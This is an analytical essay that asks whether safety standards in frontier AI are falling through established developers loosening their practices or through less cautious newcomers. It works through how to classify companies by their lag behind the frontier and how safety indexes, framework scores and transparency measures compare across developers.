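# Falling safety standards in frontier AI: established developers loosening their practices versus less cautious newcomers

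## Two ways an industry's safety practice can decline

Frontier AI developers are companies whose best models match the most capable available or are at most a few months behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their safety practice is everything they do to keep those models from causing serious harm, including testing them before release, guarding the model files against theft, blocking dangerous uses and publishing the test results. Safety practice across the industry can decline because companies already at the frontier (established developers) do less than they used to, or because companies that never did as much (entrants) reach the frontier. Both can happen at once.

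Suppose an inspector scores three companies out of 10 for safety and gives each a 6. A year later the industry average has dropped to 5. All three may have slipped to 5, or all three may still score 6 while a fourth company has entered with a 2 ((6 + 6 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 5). The average alone doesn't show which happened, and the right response depends on it. If the three slipped, it makes sense to hold them to their old promises or find out what pushed them to lower their standards. If they never changed, that effort is wasted, because the problem is the newcomer, which may have made no such promises.

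The within-firm change is the part of a change in the average score that comes from companies present at both dates. The entry effect is the part that comes from adding companies with different scores, and the exit effect is the part that comes from companies dropping out of the comparison.

### Drift toward the limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, studied how well-designed operations end in disasters that nobody chose. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: the point where the firm goes broke, the point where the workload is more than staff will bear, and the limit of safe operation.

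People inside this space have freedom to try small variations, because no rulebook covers every detail of a job. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to reduce effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work toward the safety limit. Each step is small and saves money or effort, and the organisation very likely reaches the limit without anyone deciding that it should.

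Safety practice can decline unnoticed because engineers protect hazardous systems with several layers of defence, so that one failure does no harm on its own. A worker who skips a check therefore sees nothing bad happen, and the check starts to look optional. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on which other defences people elsewhere have neglected, and the worker usually can't see that. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, the causes lay in ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the berths. Different people managed these, each trying to run one part of the business cheaply. By then, on Rasmussen's account, an ordinary slip was bound to set off the accident sooner or later.

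Safety campaigns counter this pressure, but only while someone keeps them going. Wider safety margins can also help less than expected, because people adapt and use them up. Rasmussen thought it more promising to find the limit of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it.

Rasmussen's main cases (Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl) all ended in catastrophe, so they can't show how often commercial pressure leads to one. Airline records are a fairer test because they include airlines that didn't crash. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reported that among 35 US carriers, an operating margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year, and over 15% fewer fatal ones. That fits the idea that companies under financial pressure take less care over safety. But the link looked strongest at small and mid-size airlines and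 may not have held at the very largest, so we can't assume that the same pressure affects every company equally.

AI companies face costs of this kind. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, which a company under pressure has a reason to cut. But Rasmussen's model doesn't fully fit AI companies, because it describes slippage that nobody announces, and they often weaken a promise publicly, in a new, dated version of a policy. "Loosening" here means any weakening of a company's own practice or promises, announced or unnoticed. "Drift" means only gradual loosening caused by cost and competition. A single abrupt change of policy is loosening but not drift, though a series of small published changes could be both.

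### A change in who is in the industry

In an entry effect, less cautious newcomers lower an industry's overall safety standards, even if no company loosens its own practices. Rasmussen briefly mentions a similar concern. After a Scandinavian ferry accident, a marine safety official worried on television that banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, were increasingly operating the ships. That change could make shipping less safe even if every experienced shipping company remained as careful as before.

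The best-documented precedent is the American airline industry after 1978, when the federal government gave up economic regulation of it. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, set out the popular fears of the time, and two of them match the two routes exactly. Competition would press airlines to spend less on safety, and inexperienced new carriers would get into the market. (People also worried about crowded skies.)

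Rose reports calculations by Barnett and Higgins in which a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. In the later period, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on a group of 19 new carriers. Flying became much safer overall, but the newcomers made the improvement smaller. Together the figures imply that they did so with only about one flight in twenty. Their figure is based on just three fatal accidents, each at a different carrier, and the other 16 had no passenger deaths.

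AI companies' scores also differ enough that an average depends on which companies it includes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published safety policies, gives Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21% in its discussion of governance. Anthropic and OpenAI alone average 42%. Adding Microsoft and Amazon lowers the average to 32.5%, even though no company has changed its policy. Microsoft and Amazon are not newcomers to technology, so this calculation only illustrates how much an average can change when companies are added.

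### What AI companies do and promise

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models. Before releasing one, developers commonly run dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They publish the results in a system card (also called a model card), a document released with the model that also describes its risks and safeguards.

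A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Most rely on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls if-then commitments, under which the company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which requires them while the model is still in development. In Rasmussen's terms, companies use these thresholds to try to mark the limit of safe operation in advance. The mark is rough because AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

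Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the safeguards are inadequate. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting release but not development, and Cohere had neither. Two companies with frameworks may therefore have promised quite different things. Bengio and colleagues found little outside evidence on whether companies keep their promises, partly because no standard external audit exists.

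Releasing a model with open weights means letting anyone download its trained parameters. The developer can't recall them or enforce safeguards on the copies. This makes open release hard to score, because a company could test a model carefully and still be unable to stop its misuse later.

### A short timeline

- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **2023.** Meta released its first Llama model. Elon Musk founded xAI in the United States, and Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in China.
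- **September 2023.** Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of their own. Four more joined later.
- **December 2024.** Seventeen Chinese companies made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model with open weights.
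- **2025.** Twelve companies published or updated frameworks, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- **February 2026.** Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.
- **August 2026.** OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin reported.
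- **November 2026.** Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

New companies entered the field and developers made new safety promises over much the same years, which is a large part of why people can give opposite accounts of this period.

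### Three questions about the record

The number of safety frameworks has grown, but the promises in them can weaken at the same time, so the count doesn't show whether safety practices have declined. The evidence on airlines is also mixed. Moses and Savage found that the accident rate of large jet carriers fell 36% between 1970–78 and 1979–87, while reports described less experienced pilots and more postponed maintenance. Researchers could at least compare accident rates in aviation. Rasmussen pointed out that for very rare and very large accidents, there are too few past cases to learn from, and the worst outcomes that AI companies plan for are of this kind. People assessing AI safety therefore have to rely mostly on what companies do and promise.

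Established developers have made some of their practices stricter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's decision to delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that was simply loosening its standards would be unlikely to give up that much time. A smaller sign appears in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which reports that in October 2026 the company met a target for attacking its own safeguards that it had set for January 2027, though this is Anthropic's own assessment. Neither example rules out a decline at other companies, at an earlier time,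 or in other parts of Anthropic's practice.

The airline studies suggest that, if safety practices in frontier AI did decline, it would be hard to tell whether loosening by established developers or the arrival of less cautious ones contributed more. In Barnett and Higgins's fatality figures, new carriers were more than 13 times as dangerous as established ones. Yet a study by Evans, which Rose also reviews, counted accidents of every size and found that the newcomers' rate was less than half that of established carriers, other things equal. The results also depended on which carriers were counted as new. Researchers counted World Airlines as an entrant, although it had flown charters before deregulation, and it had two accidents and a fatal accident rate of 51 per million departures in 1981–85. One debatable classification like this can change the result a lot when the group is small, and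 the group of frontier AI companies is even smaller.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives a reason to think that less cautious newcomers could cause established companies to loosen their practices. Speed is worth more in a race, so we should expect racing companies to put less into responsible development. A company that expects to lose its place has a further incentive to cut back so it can keep up. Suppose a fourth company scoring 2 joins the inspector's three, and the others drop from 6 to 5 because they fear losing customers to it. The average is now 4.25. The drop from 6 to 5 correctly counts as a within-firm change, since established companies made it, but it would not have happened without the newcomer.

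That is only an argument about incentives, and it applies equally to rivalry among the established companies. They might also have dropped a safeguard because it turned out not to work. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence about timing and motives, which the scores don't provide. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If a newcomer's arrival caused the loosening, binding only the three older companies to their promises would leave the pressure on them unchanged.

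## Deciding which companies are established and which are new

Sorting AI companies into established and new raises questions like the one over whether World Airways, a former charter carrier, counted as new. We have to decide how close to the best model a company must be to count as a frontier developer, when it got that close, and by what date it must have done so to count as established. Reasonable people can answer differently, and for about half the companies, a small change in one answer is enough to change the label.

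### How close counts as the frontier

A company's leaderboard rank is the easiest measure to look up. The Future of Life Institute used the Arena leaderboard, where users vote on which model gave the better answer, when choosing the nine developers to grade in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). But a rank depends on the number of rivals as well as the quality of the model. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on 11 April 2026, the selection date, and nearly lost its place in the index. The institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in research, and DeepSeek released its V4 model on 24 April. DeepSeek's grade was the second lowest, so dropping it would have raised the average from 1.27 to 1.38, on a scale that ends at 4.3, without any company becoming safer.

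Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is harder to dispute, and developers know it before release. But some companies get far more capability from the same amount of compute than others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations and DeepSeek trained R1 with about 3.5 × 10²⁴, a hundredth as many. Yet R1 scored slightly higher (139.9 against 139.2) on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A compute threshold could easily include xAI and exclude DeepSeek even though their models were about equally good.

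The remaining option is to measure the gap between models in days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) had scored at least as high. Days are easier to compare across years than benchmark points, and they don't depend on the number of competitors.

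On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, had given a gap about twice as long as Moonshot's. The estimates differ partly because Raschka used a general index and Barry looked only at cybersecurity. Barry's best open-weight model was also a different one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Moonshot didn't publish the weights of K3.1 Pro until 4 November.

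A company can appear three months behind the frontier or ten, depending on who is measuring, and the kind of test matters even within cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that on short tasks Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it only matched one released almost seven months before, though AISI had fewer of these tests and treated them as weaker evidence. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they can see.

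Even two general indexes can give different lags for the same model. Raschka put R1 at 130 days behind closed models when it was released, which is exactly the time since OpenAI released o1-preview. On Epoch's scores, R1 beat o1-preview, and the first closed model to match R1 was the full version of o1, released only 34 days before R1.

Counting days can also mislead because progress comes in jumps, so a company four months behind may be nearly level or a long way back. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind on Epoch's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on that index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, scored 174, so a single release added as many points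 as the average four-month gap.

All of this covers only publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leading company holds back a model because it is dangerous, the public frontier stops advancing and its rivals seem to catch up. An established developer's caution could therefore cause a follower to be classified as an entrant while it is still behind.

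From here on, a company reaches the frontier when it releases a model whose score the best closed models first reached no more than four months earlier. The scores are Epoch's general scores, or Raschka's for later models that Epoch's data doesn't cover. A three-month limit would postpone Anthropic's arrival to 2024, because Claude 2 came out 119 days after OpenAI's GPT-4. A six-month limit would add Amazon and bring Moonshot's arrival forward to January 2026. The drawback of a four-month limit is that the best open-weight models also lag by four months on average, so several companies are very close to the limit.

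### Dating an arrival

The date a company first appeared in a safety ranking would be simpler to use, but it depends on when researchers started looking at the company, which may be a year after it began to matter. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which ranks developers by how much they disclose, scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, although all three had released models close to the frontier in 2024. A company's founding date can be too early. xAI and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023, but neither had a competitive model that year.

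The date of the first model within the limit avoids both problems, although "release" can mean two things. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and published the weights 12 days later. It was 52 days behind by the first date and 64 by the second. The earlier date makes more sense for deciding whether a company has arrived, though the later one matters more to anybody worried about copies that the developer can't recall.

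Companies can also fall behind and then partly catch up. On Epoch's scores, Meta was 33 days behind with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 205 days behind with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and 62 days behind with Muse Spark a year after that. If we removed Meta in 2025 and put it back in 2026, we would record an exit effect and an entry effect that came only from one company's uneven research record. The Future of Life Institute avoids this by also considering companies that once had a leading model and still invest in new ones, and we use the same rule. It also covers Google, which trained its PaLM model in 2022 with nearly eight times the compute of OpenAI's InstructGPT but had fallen behind GPT-4 by the end of 2023. The drawback is that a company like France's Mistral stays on the list long after its peak.

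### The starting date, and the case of Anthropic

The end of 2023 is a reasonable cutoff for counting a company as established, because companies had begun to publish safety frameworks by then and xAI and DeepSeek were still well behind the leading developers. With a cutoff at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind would count as established, and neither had yet published a framework that it could loosen. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all reached the frontier by the end of 2024, so a cutoff then would leave hardly any newcomers to study.

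The labels stay fixed from that date. In a later comparison of 2025 with 2026, for example, xAI is present in both years, so any decline in its score is a within-firm change. But xAI is still an entrant, so its decline belongs under "change after entry" rather than with the established developers.

Anthropic counts as an established developer if the comparison starts at the end of 2023, but as a newcomer if it starts with ChatGPT, because Anthropic released its first public model in March 2023. Anthropic has the highest grade in the institute's 2026 index, 2.66, against 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, so including it raises the established group's average from about 2.1 to 2.3. The 2026 grades don't show how the three compared in 2023, but Anthropic did publish the first safety framework within months of its first release.

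So new companies don't necessarily lower standards. One careful newcomer is little evidence of how the typical one behaves, and Anthropic could have raised the average while also making the race faster. Still, the chosen start date excludes Anthropic, the best-graded newcomer, from the entrant group, which makes entrants look worse as a group than they would in a comparison starting in 2022.

### Meta

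Meta is the hardest company to classify as established or new, and the choice matters a lot because its transparency score fell by half between 2024 and 2025 (Wan et al.).

Meta could be called established because it had run a large AI laboratory for about a decade before it released the first Llama model in February 2023. It had plenty of money, experienced researchers and a public record. Wan and colleagues' ranking has included Meta since the first edition in 2023, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If such a company discloses less than it used to, most people would call that loosening, and it would seem odd to attribute it to newcomers.

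Meta had a large laboratory before it had a frontier model. It trained the biggest of its first Llama models with about one-fortieth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, gave Llama 2 70B an average of 39.9 on four benchmarks, against 75.7 for OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. In April 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B still scored lower than GPT-4 had 13 months earlier. Meta first came within four months of the frontier in July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B, so it counts as an entrant under the rule above.

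It seems better to treat the Meta of 2026 as the same developer, since the company still answers for the promises it made earlier. One could argue that it is a different one, because Wan and colleagues list it among companies that had dramatically changed their structure, and because it released Muse Spark as a closed model after years of publishing weights.

Whether Meta counts as established or new depends on the question. It belongs with the established developers if we want to know whether organisations with long experience became less careful, and with the entrants if we want to know how the group of companies at the frontier changed. Both questions are sensible, so we need to run the calculations both ways, and any conclusion that holds under only one classification is weak.

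### The other entrants

xAI and DeepSeek are the clearer cases. Both were young companies with no earlier frontier model, and both came within the limit in December 2024. (xAI announced Grok-2 that August, but Epoch scored the December version.) By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest score in Epoch's data, ahead of OpenAI's o3 by a fraction of a point. DeepSeek is clear on Epoch's scores but not on every index. On Raschka's, R1 would miss a four-month limit by about a week.

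Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, came within 91 days of the frontier in September 2024, but its Qwen 3.6 Max preview was more than six months behind in April 2026. Mistral qualifies because of only one model, Mistral Large 2, which was 106 days behind in July 2024. Its Mistral Medium 3 was nearly eight months behind in May 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was eight months behind in April 2026, so Z.ai doesn't qualify on general ability, though GLM-5.2 would have qualified on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

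Moonshot was the last to arrive, and its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when the weights came out, just outside a three-month limit. In October 2026, Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had given K3.1 Pro 55 points, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (both 53) and below only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it also overtook Meta's Muse Wonder and models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot isn't among the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, so the index has no grade for the strongest open-weight developer of late 2026.

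The lags below come from Epoch's scores except where the table names Raschka.

| Company | Arrival at the frontier | Days behind at release | Classification from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before 2023 | None (leader) | Established |
| Google DeepMind | Before 2023 (PaLM) | No comparable score | Established |
| Anthropic | July 2023 (Claude 2) | 119 | Established, but an entrant if the comparison starts in 2022 |
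| **Meta** | July 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 33, or 71 according to Raschka | **Run both ways: established and entrant** |
| Mistral | July 2024 (Mistral Large 2) | 106 | Entrant, borderline |
| Alibaba | September 2024 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 91 | Entrant, borderline |
| xAI | December 2024 (Grok-2) | 91 | Entrant |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 (V3) | 105 | Entrant |
| Moonshot | July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 95 according to Raschka | Entrant, borderline |
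| Z.ai | Not within four months | 243 (GLM-5.1) | Entrant only under a looser limit |
| Amazon | Not within four months | 175 (Ergo) according to Raschka | Entrant only under a looser limit |

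## Choosing a measure of safety practice

Researchers have scored AI companies on four different things: what they promise, for example in a safety framework; what they disclose, for example in a system card; what they do, such as how they test models and guard the model files; and what harm results. A company can get better on one of these while getting worse on another, so whether we find that the industry declined can depend on which score we pick.

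### Why the measures come apart

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute read the new policy as offering only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Whether the company appears to have loosened or tightened its safety practice in 2026 therefore depends on whether we measure only its policies or only its releases.

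xAI committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a system card, as researchers at the non-profit SaferAI note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

A company can disclose more about its safety practices without improving them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no public evidence, as of the end of 2024, of how 11 of 16 companies protected their model weights from theft. A year later, Wan and colleagues credited 8 of 13 companies with disclosing such measures, partly because some had published new information for the transparency index. The two samples only partly overlap, and some companies may have improved their security. But a company that had guarded its weights well all along would show the same change if it first disclosed its measures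 when asked.

We ultimately care about harm, but harm depends on much more than how careful a company is. A chatbot with many users will produce more lawsuits than an equally safe one with few. A company that investigates misuse will also find more of it. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted. Rasmussen's account implies that the absence of harm is also weak evidence of safe practice.

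### Scoring promises

SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them with safeguards and governs the whole process. Each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the total. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it didn't mention the subject. Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than vague wording such as "we may consider".

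The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. A company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion from its peers would still score only 54%, so the differences between companies are more informative than their distance from 100%.

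Even the differences in scores reflect what companies' documents say, though. SaferAI checked whether a framework described a process, which doesn't show whether the process is any good. A company could set its danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one, while a careful company with a terse policy would score badly. Meta (21%) scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind (20%) because its framework described threats in more detail and DeepMind's used more hedged wording. The experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index looked at a wider range of evidence and put DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

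SaferAI used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% doesn't reflect the weaker pause commitment of February 2026. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, as it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

The biggest problem in comparing established developers with entrants is that only companies with a framework get a score. Mistral and Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish one but hadn't, and SaferAI left them out instead of giving them zero. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise and had no framework either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind average 29%. The two entrants with scores, Meta and xAI, average 18.5%, but counting Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek as zeros lowers the entrants' average to about 7%. Zero may be a little harsh, since a company can make safety pledges without a framework. Still, leaving these companies out makes the entrants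 look much better than they are on this measure.

### Checking whether companies kept their promises

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the weights, report publicly on safety and help people recognise AI-generated images and audio. Wang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only evidence the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024.

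OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Anthropic met 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Meta and Amazon 66.7% each. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

These scores are much higher than SaferAI's, but some of the points were easy to get. Companies that made no images or audio automatically passed the four indicators on labelling them. All 16 companies passed an indicator on information sharing because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. The scorers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta passed on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A reviewer in the AI Safety Index judged Meta's protection of children by its results instead, citing a jury finding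 of $375 million against the company. Both assessments can be fair, because a company can take a constructive step and still have bad results.

The opposite error is also possible. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so, especially on security. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't exceed 20.8%. Even the correct figure reflects only what companies published about their security, and their actual security may have been better.

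The promises were also vague. It is hard to say, for example, whether a company has broken a promise to "advance privacy". Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and initially agreed on only 75.6% of the scores. The frameworks that companies published later have a similar problem with follow-through. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) warned that implementation of these frameworks can be mixed.

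### Scoring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators about what a company makes public. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. Two team members scored each indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time, and then discussed the rest. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

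This is a careful measure of transparency, but much of it has little to do with safety. A company earns points for disclosing its water use, its training costs and how it pays for licensed data. OpenAI scored 35 out of 100 overall and DeepSeek 32. On the five indicators about risks, OpenAI got 60% and DeepSeek 20%, and on the five about safeguards built into the model, OpenAI got 80% and DeepSeek 20%. DeepSeek made up most of the difference by disclosing more about its computing power and the design of its model. The indicators on risks and safeguards suit a study of safety better than the total, but with only five in each group, one answer changes a company's result by 20 percentage points.

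The headline average also includes companies that aren't at the frontier, such as IBM, which scored 95, the highest in the history of the index. All 13 companies averaged 40.69, but the eight that have reached the frontier by the four-month rule averaged about 30.

Comparing scores across years is harder still. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged from the previous edition, wrote 55 new ones, and changed, split or merged old ones to get the other 36. They made some stricter because companies had been getting points for statements as empty as saying that a language model can generate text. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the questions were harder and the set of companies was different, so the drop doesn't show how much openness declined, if it did.

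The scores also depend on who prepared the report. Seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025 and averaged 54. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those averaged 25. Companies that refuse to take part may be more secretive, and there is some evidence that they are. On six indicators that outsiders could check equally easily for every company, the companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But that gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in overall scores, so a good part of the overall difference probably comes from who prepared the report.

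This makes it harder to compare established developers with entrants. OpenAI and Google prepared their own reports, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not. If we added those four to the average and it fell, some of the apparent entry effect would come from their not having prepared reports. Anthropic is an exception. It didn't prepare a report either, though it commented extensively on the one the researchers wrote, and it still scored 46, more than any other frontier developer.

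Yes-or-no scoring can also miss a gradual decline in disclosure, because a company can give less detail each year and still earn the point. In the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs, which makes language models for businesses, gave exact numbers for the chips it used. In 2025 it said it had used about 1,500 chips, split roughly 60:40 between two suppliers, and its score on the indicator didn't change.

### Grading everything together

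The AI Safety Index combines all four kinds of evidence. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect the evidence, and seven outside experts use it to assign letter grades, though not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

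The experts have no fixed weights within a domain, so one may let a single terrible incident outweigh eight good results, while another may not. This leaves room for good judgement but makes a grade hard to explain. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The experts sometimes interpreted the same lack of evidence differently. On how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found nothing to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation.

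Averaging the domains equally gives an indicator more weight when its domain has fewer of them. If an expert treats all the indicators in a domain alike, one about safety frameworks counts for 1/24 of the overall score, and one about information sharing counts for only 1/60. No weighting is obviously correct, but a different one could change the order of companies with similar scores.

Most of the evidence is public, and the institute has to assume that official reports are truthful. It surveyed the nine companies to fill some of the gaps, and five replied: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Replying is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores the survey loses credit and also misses the chance to supply helpful evidence. xAI replied to the previous edition's survey but not to this one, so its low score in 2026 may partly reflect its failure to reply.

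The domain grades are more useful than the overall score for our purposes. Alibaba and xAI have fairly similar totals, 0.87 and 0.65, but Alibaba got an F for assessing risks and a C- for current harms, while xAI got a D- and an F. The domain grades also have limits. The risk assessment domain is meant to cover what companies do rather than what they promise, but a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would still do badly. The current harms domain combines benchmark results with real incidents, and the institute regards benchmark performance as a floor.

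The index is easier to compare across editions than the transparency index. In 2026 the institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use, both in the current harms domain. The expert panel stayed largely the same, with one new member.

### Observing practice from outside

Researchers can test models directly instead of relying on companies' own accounts. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI attacked four companies' models in the same way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's failed. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

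Tests like these are the best evidence of whether a safeguard works. They don't reveal how long a company tested a model before release, whether managers overruled the safety staff or how well the company guards its weights. To find that out, someone has to look inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are among those working toward rigorous third-party assessments. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These audits may eventually produce a proper measure of practice, but too late to provide a series of scores for 2022 to 2026.

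### The missing newcomers

The table shows how the companies did on the four main instruments. Most of the gaps are among the entrants.

| Company | AI Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI framework score | White House commitments, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 41 | 20% | 76.7% |
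| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 16% | Didn't sign |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | No framework | Didn't sign |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | No framework | Didn't sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | No framework | Didn't sign |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Not scored | No framework | Didn't sign |
| Moonshot | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Didn't sign |

Meta is the only entrant with a score for the White House commitments, and we could just as well call it established, so the study can't help us compare the two groups. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. This gap is weak evidence that companies that never signed would have done worse still, because xAI was only just starting up in July 2023 and a Chinese company had little reason to make promises to the American government.

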